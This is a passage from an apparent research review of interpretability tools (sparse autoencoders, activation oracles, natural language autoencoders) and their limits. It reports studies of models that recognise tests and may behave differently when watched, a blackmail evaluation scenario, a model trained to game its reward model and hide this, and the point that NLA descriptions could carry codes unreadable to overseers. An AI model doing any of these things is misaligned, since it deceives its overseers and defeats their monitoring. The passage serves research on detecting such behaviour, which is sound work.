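Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score will make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They picked the non-SAE method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes included. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and the best other method scores 0.90, but their test scores are 0.88 and 0.89. Including SAE probes would then lower the recorded test score by 0.01.

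With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or imbalanced classes either. With noisy labels or shifted inputs, validation performance is a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted inputs.

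For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic result in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That study had combined information from all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same for their SAE probes, the share of datasets on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that also combined information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

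The main experiments used only layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers chose because the non-SAE methods did best there. This may be unfair to SAEs. A concept could have its own feature at one layer and be spread over many features at another, so using the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than one that can use the whole activation. A fairer test would use validation data to choose the best layer for each method. This seems unlikely to reverse such a consistent result, but it could narrow the gap.

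### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and published a large collection of them for Gemma 2. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported on a task with a clear safety use, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm, even when a jailbreak disguises the request.

They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to capitalize a dangerous-sounding text. The team expected ordinary linear probes to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to do better on the new data, because probes that use a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

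Linear probes were close to perfect even on the new prompts, while the best single SAE features did worse. Probes that combined five or more SAE features closed most of the gap. They were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well than linear probes. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but did not close the remaining gap. Linear probes also did slightly worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some relevant information.

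The team gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing models before and after further training. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have justified this. They also cite AxBench, the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the small number of convincing successes. They have similar doubts about related methods such as transcoders, but they still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling model behaviour.

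Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that probe generalisation was the wrong test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, writing that they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better on this test.

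Another reader pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. Predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, might be a fairer test.

These objections weaken the evidence that SAEs fail to find a network's own concepts. But a company that wants to detect harmful requests needs a detector for the human concept, and the linear probe detected that better.

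### Why good reconstruction proves little

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. A high FVE doesn't show that a dictionary contains the network's own features, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

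Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs had an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these SAEs found only three.

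In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features have little effect on the average reconstruction error, but a safety team may care about them in particular, since a model might seldom be deceptive. These activations were still simpler than a real model's because each direction was active independently of the others.

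A sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong features when one concept implies another. For example, if "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" is (0, 1), then the word "sun" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). With one feature for each concept, "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the feature for "short" is instead (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two concepts, it can reconstruct "short" by itself at a strength of 1.41. The penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$ and the reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" feature is now active on "sun" and not on "short".

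*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this "feature absorption" and reports a case in a real SAE. One feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, so the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information through that component.

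"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. None of the SAEs matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. If absorption affects a feature for deception in the same way, that feature could look reliable in most tests but still fail to activate on a particular kind of deception.

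### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs recovered a network's own features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M.

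Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had convincing labels, so a good label doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature. Older SAEs that use the $\lambda\|z\|_1$ penalty were more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs, but TopK did best in the later test with known directions, which complicates the choice between designs.

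Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Labels for unstable features also mentioned fragments of words much more often than labels for stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%).

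Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each SAE divided that subspace differently, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

This is a practical improvement, though GPT-2 is small, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement as SAEs grew. A stable feature can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run might learn the same misleading "starts with S" feature.

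### Random networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned concepts should be low for it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, labels predicted feature activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

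The features did differ in a way the score did not capture. In random networks, they tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. An SAE may therefore describe a random network correctly, because such a network still passes on which word it received. If so, good labels indicate that the features are easy to describe, as single-word features always are.

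Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. In a looser version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The looser version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test, with an FVE of 0.79 against 0.85 and a label score of 0.88 against 0.90. They conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

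The conclusion is reasonable, but the looser version is much less random than its description suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still align each feature with a new direction far more closely than chance would.

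Fully fixed directions did clearly worse on some tests. FVE fell to 0.58, and the score on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But when a probe could use only one feature, fixed and trained directions both reached 70% accuracy at one level of sparsity. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

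Two other comparisons from 2026 also favour trained dictionaries over random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, such as terms in two languages or statements in formal mathematics. Trained features significantly outperformed a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task.

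However, beating a random dictionary does not show that an SAE outperforms simpler methods. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a steering test on a model trained on astronomical data. All 15 SAEs beat a random direction of the same length, but only two beat difference-in-means. Changing the random seed alone moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would steer well.

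### Finding what nobody labelled

The main reason to use an SAE instead of a linear probe is that it can find concepts nobody has labeled. That reason doesn't apply in most of these comparisons, because they start with a concept that a researcher has already chosen.

While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before running the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too, since they could otherwise have learned the same false cue. The published results therefore understate what the SAEs contributed.

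Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature for full stops distinguished the two well because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature was often active on plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". The researchers had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

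Simpler methods led to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for AI writing over a large collection of text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences. Searching with SAEs was still quicker, because their features already had labels in a public database. A probe also gives only one direction, so it could miss a cue that is only the second or third most important. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE was trained without the sentences' labels.

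Marks sees a different use for SAEs, which is to remove a known cue without data that isolate it. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which every doctor is a man. A researcher can read the labels of the features it relies on and switch off those about gender, without collecting biographies of female doctors. Marks accepts that deleting gendered words also works well here, so the task is a weaker demonstration than it first seemed. He also notes that searching the training data by meaning was competitive with SAEs in an audit of a model with a hidden objective. A commenter doubted that researchers would often lack the data to isolate a cue, because a team with time for interpretability work could usually collect it.

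### Are newer SAEs better?

Some SAEs are designed to fix absorption directly. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the first features have to cover general concepts on their own. Smith and colleagues think this design reduces absorption substantially. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a design meant to learn feature hierarchies explicitly.

It is less clear that such changes help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

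The benchmarks may be too unreliable to detect progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of the SAEBench metrics ablate features and check whether the right concept disappears, and scores on these could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. On one version of these metrics, a widely used SAE scored 0.094 on average, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

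The most reliable task-based measure was a probing test based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. It could distinguish very different SAEs but was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. On several measures, including one version of this probing test, a different SAE scored best with each seed.

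## Can explanations of activations in plain language be trusted?

Plain-language explanations of activations can suggest what a model might be doing, but many of the statements in them are false, so researchers have to check each one with another method. The language model that writes the explanations can fluently describe anything that has a name, including things that aren't in the activations.

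### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To make one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token. After the second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length as $h$:

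$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h$ is (3,4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0,10), the oracle continues from (3,9).

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about a conversation's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. For example, it must infer from activations that the prompt instructed the model to talk like a pirate. The second kind consists of yes-or-no questions made from classification datasets. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activation, which needs no labels.

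The researchers then tested oracles on fine-tuned models that held information missing from the input text. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another set of models had learned facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, versus about 5% for models without oracle training.

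These tests are fairly convincing because the oracle couldn't have found the answers in the text. In ordinary use it often can, because an oracle that has learned to predict nearby tokens can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested public oracles for Qwen3 models and attributed many of their apparent successes to text inversion. It also reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when the researchers pushed for specifics.

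Part of the problem may be the training questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation often doesn't contain the answer to a system-prompt question in any readable form, so training on such questions may reward guessing. It splits a model's written reasoning in two and trains on questions about the second part, using activations from the first. A language model writes questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. This reduced hallucination and vagueness by a modest but significant amount. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer the question from that text alone.

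An oracle's answer also depends on how researchers word the question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They also reversed the two options and averaged the results, in case the oracle was biased towards whichever came last. This corrects for order, but the question still names the possible answers.

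### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model:

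- The **verbaliser** receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
- The **reconstructor** reads only $z$ and outputs an activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. It keeps the target's layers up to the one under study and adds a learned linear adjustment at the end.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description takes the place of an SAE's numerical code.

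The verbaliser has not been trained to take an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. To give it a better starting point, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Claude was given only the text, so its descriptions were guesses about the activations.

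Reinforcement learning comes next. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and each one earns the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2.$$

Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its warm-start version.

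As with SAEs, researchers measure success by FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar{h}$ and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

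NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbaliser also generates up to about 500 tokens per activation, so researchers usually apply it to only part of a long transcript.

### A high score does not require true sentences

The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

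Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "Spanish" and "Russian" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions and the FVE would be unchanged, but a person reading the descriptions would get both languages wrong. The same holds for any consistent relabelling, so no FVE is high enough to guarantee that the descriptions are accurate as a person would read them. The proof does not establish whether FVE and accuracy are correlated in the NLAs that people actually train.

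In practice, the warm start and the penalty seem to prevent most secret codes, though a description in ordinary English can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The FVE should have fallen sharply if the reconstructor had relied on a code hidden in the exact wording. Denamganaï tested each of two NLAs' descriptions with the other's reconstructor. The outside reconstructor did no worse than the original for Qwen2.5-7B, but somewhat worse for Gemma-3-12B.

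### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that NLA descriptions reflect what a model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model usually wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

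The researchers rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them as a steering vector. Steering worked roughly half the time. When it was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, but some completions were partly incoherent.

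The vector may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" because that word was in the edited text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit reversed only the described consequence of giving an even number.

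Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a useful steering vector. They are weaker evidence that the original sentences were true. A good control would be to write a false description of the model's plan, edit it the same way, and see whether the resulting vector steers just as well.

### How often the statements are true

The couplet's description also quoted text that was never in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Researchers call such specific but false statements confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common they were by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and compare each with the input text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

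The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the passage didn't mention.

A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and treating individual details with suspicion. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations have much in common, which could lead the verbaliser to repeat a mistake. The researchers also established the pattern only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and it may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

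The reconstructor is not much help in spotting false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that such tests measure the wrong thing. If reversing a claim changes the reconstruction, this shows that the reconstructor is sensitive to the claim, but the target model's sensitivity to it can be quite different.

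The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, across the four released NLAs, the share of claims unsupported by the source text ranged from 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B to 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

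These figures may somewhat understate how accurate the descriptions were, because the judge saw only the text before the activation and could mark a correct description of what the model expected next as unsupported. The descriptions still carried enough information for a language model, using only the description, to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. But it could presumably do this from the theme alone, even if every name in the description were wrong.

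Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, both unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites an experiment showing that a high FVE can mean little. Researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

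| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible, as Lek and colleagues found.

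The researchers suggested two possible causes. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last token correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph, which describes that token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. In a quick side experiment, an NLA that started from the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

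The other possible cause is that the false claims vary with the text in a consistent way. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for. This would be a milder version of the relabelling in Denamganaï's proof. Both causes could operate at once.

Two related experiments were more favourable to NLAs. In the first, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared from all descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each description.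 By the end of training, only two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it.

Training will therefore probably remove an opinion that Claude happens to insert everywhere, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the target model's own. But training removes such material because it doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not it is true, so falsehoods that vary with the text can remain.

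Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used only a fifth as much training text as Anthropic did, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than either of these NLAs, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. This is encouraging for NLAs of large models, and it is another reason not to use FVE as a measure of truth.

### Changing the reward

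If the reward allows confabulation, a different reward might reduce it. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward also ignores some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as "horizontal", which rules out two of the four directions. Left and right average to zero, as all four directions did, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero and the verbaliser earns no extra reward for the description.

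Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbaliser earns a reward for it. The share of unsupported claims fell for all three models they tested:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained, usual reward | Flow-NLA |
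|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A judge could still classify the source texts about as accurately from the descriptions. This is progress, but most claims remain unsupported, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. Adding the source text to the reward might help, but as Lek and colleagues note, it would push the verbaliser towards describing the text instead of the activation.

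*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes the more drastic step of training the target model itself to make its activations easier to decode. This training could make the model worse at predicting text. The method could help developers who control a model's training, but not an auditor who receives a finished model.

### Does the model recognise a test?

The false claims so far were about the input text, where they are easy to catch. NLAs would be most useful for things that aren't apparent from the text, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, and it might not mention its suspicion.

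In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method indirectly. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. They checked whether this measure changed as expected in three situations.

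The measured rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work also counted as test-aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

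To steer the model, the researchers built a vector from the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

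Each test has a weakness. Evaluations differ from ordinary use in topic and format, so a description might mention a benchmark because the text resembles one, whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. Steering adds the test-related direction to the same activations that the NLA describes, so it mainly shows that the NLA can describe that direction when it is present. The realism edits come closest to changing only the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but they produced the noisiest results. Together, the three tests make it likely that the measure tracks something related to evaluation awareness.

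The share of transcripts that count as aware depends on how many tokens are read, so it doesn't show how aware the model is. A transcript counts if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of doing so, the share is $1-(1-p)^{50}$. A $p$ of only 0.6% gives 26%, the figure for SWE-bench. Reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the share to 45% without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons.

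The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. Even tokens right next to such statements had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

A simpler option is to ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question might make the model notice clues it had missed, and the model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes might also avoid both problems.

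### Finding a hidden objective

The strongest practical result for NLAs comes from an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant. Researchers had trained the variant to exploit known flaws in its reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors that had an NLA but no access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

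SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text, without the documents that taught the model its objective. However, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights, unlike the SAE's, already held some knowledge of those documents. This advantage is legitimate because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, but part of what the verbaliser writes may come from knowledge in its weights and not from the activation.

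The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the flaws in the reward model. NLAs helped auditors explain the habits but didn't significantly increase the number they found.

Later work tested whether an NLA has to start from the model under audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbaliser for every fine-tuned copy of a model would take more resources than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reused existing ones on lightly fine-tuned copies, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. NLA descriptions of how a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to conceal one. On a test of detecting harmful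 fine-tuning, NLAs outperformed a method limited to conversation with the model, but not the best methods for comparing two models.

### Hypotheses or evidence?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and sometimes before any plausible cue in the prompt. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

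*Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions how much the NLA contributed to such successes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four case studies from the NLA work, including this one, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus without revealing the cause. Opus could guess the cause every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because guesses are easy to make and an investigator may have to check many wrong ones. A better test would count how many hypotheses a team has to check with and without an NLA. Still, asking a language model for ideas takes so little effort that it should be the baseline for any tool meant to generate them.

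Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also tested whether activation-reading tools help predict how changing a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. An automated predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than when it read the conversation alone.

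The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

The hidden-objective audit may have gone better because fine-tuning leaves concepts in a model's activations that appear nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can notice such a concept without explaining what caused the model's behaviour. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often a normal part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in a description. The test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues is also limited, because every cause they studied was something a researcher could find by editing the prompt. NLAs could still be more useful for causes that nobody can find this way, but they would also be harder to check in those cases.

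Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use NLA descriptions to tell true statements from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge given the NLA description had to rank the true account above the false ones. The test measures how much better the judge does with the right description than with one of an unrelated conversation, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. If the judge scores 0.60 with the unrelated description and 0.65 with the right one, the gain is 0.05 out of a possible 0.40, or 12.5%.

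Judges given NLA descriptions gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while those given the conversation gained 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers did about as badly as the descriptions, with a gain of 19%. The descriptions were still good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, because that requires only a vague but correct theme, not the accurate details needed to reject a false detail.

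Anyone with the conversation could answer those questions without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. Denamganaï got the correct label by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor therefore can't conclude that something is absent from the activation because the description omits it, and a simple probe is still worth training whenever labels are available.

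## How much can linear readouts and single neurons reveal?

Linear readouts can reveal some of the intermediate concepts a language model uses to reach an answer, and a short phrase can describe what many single neurons do. Both methods are simpler than natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and anyone with the model's weights can reproduce them. But they miss much of what a network represents, and researchers still have to choose which words, layers or neurons to report.

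### The logit lens and the tuned lens

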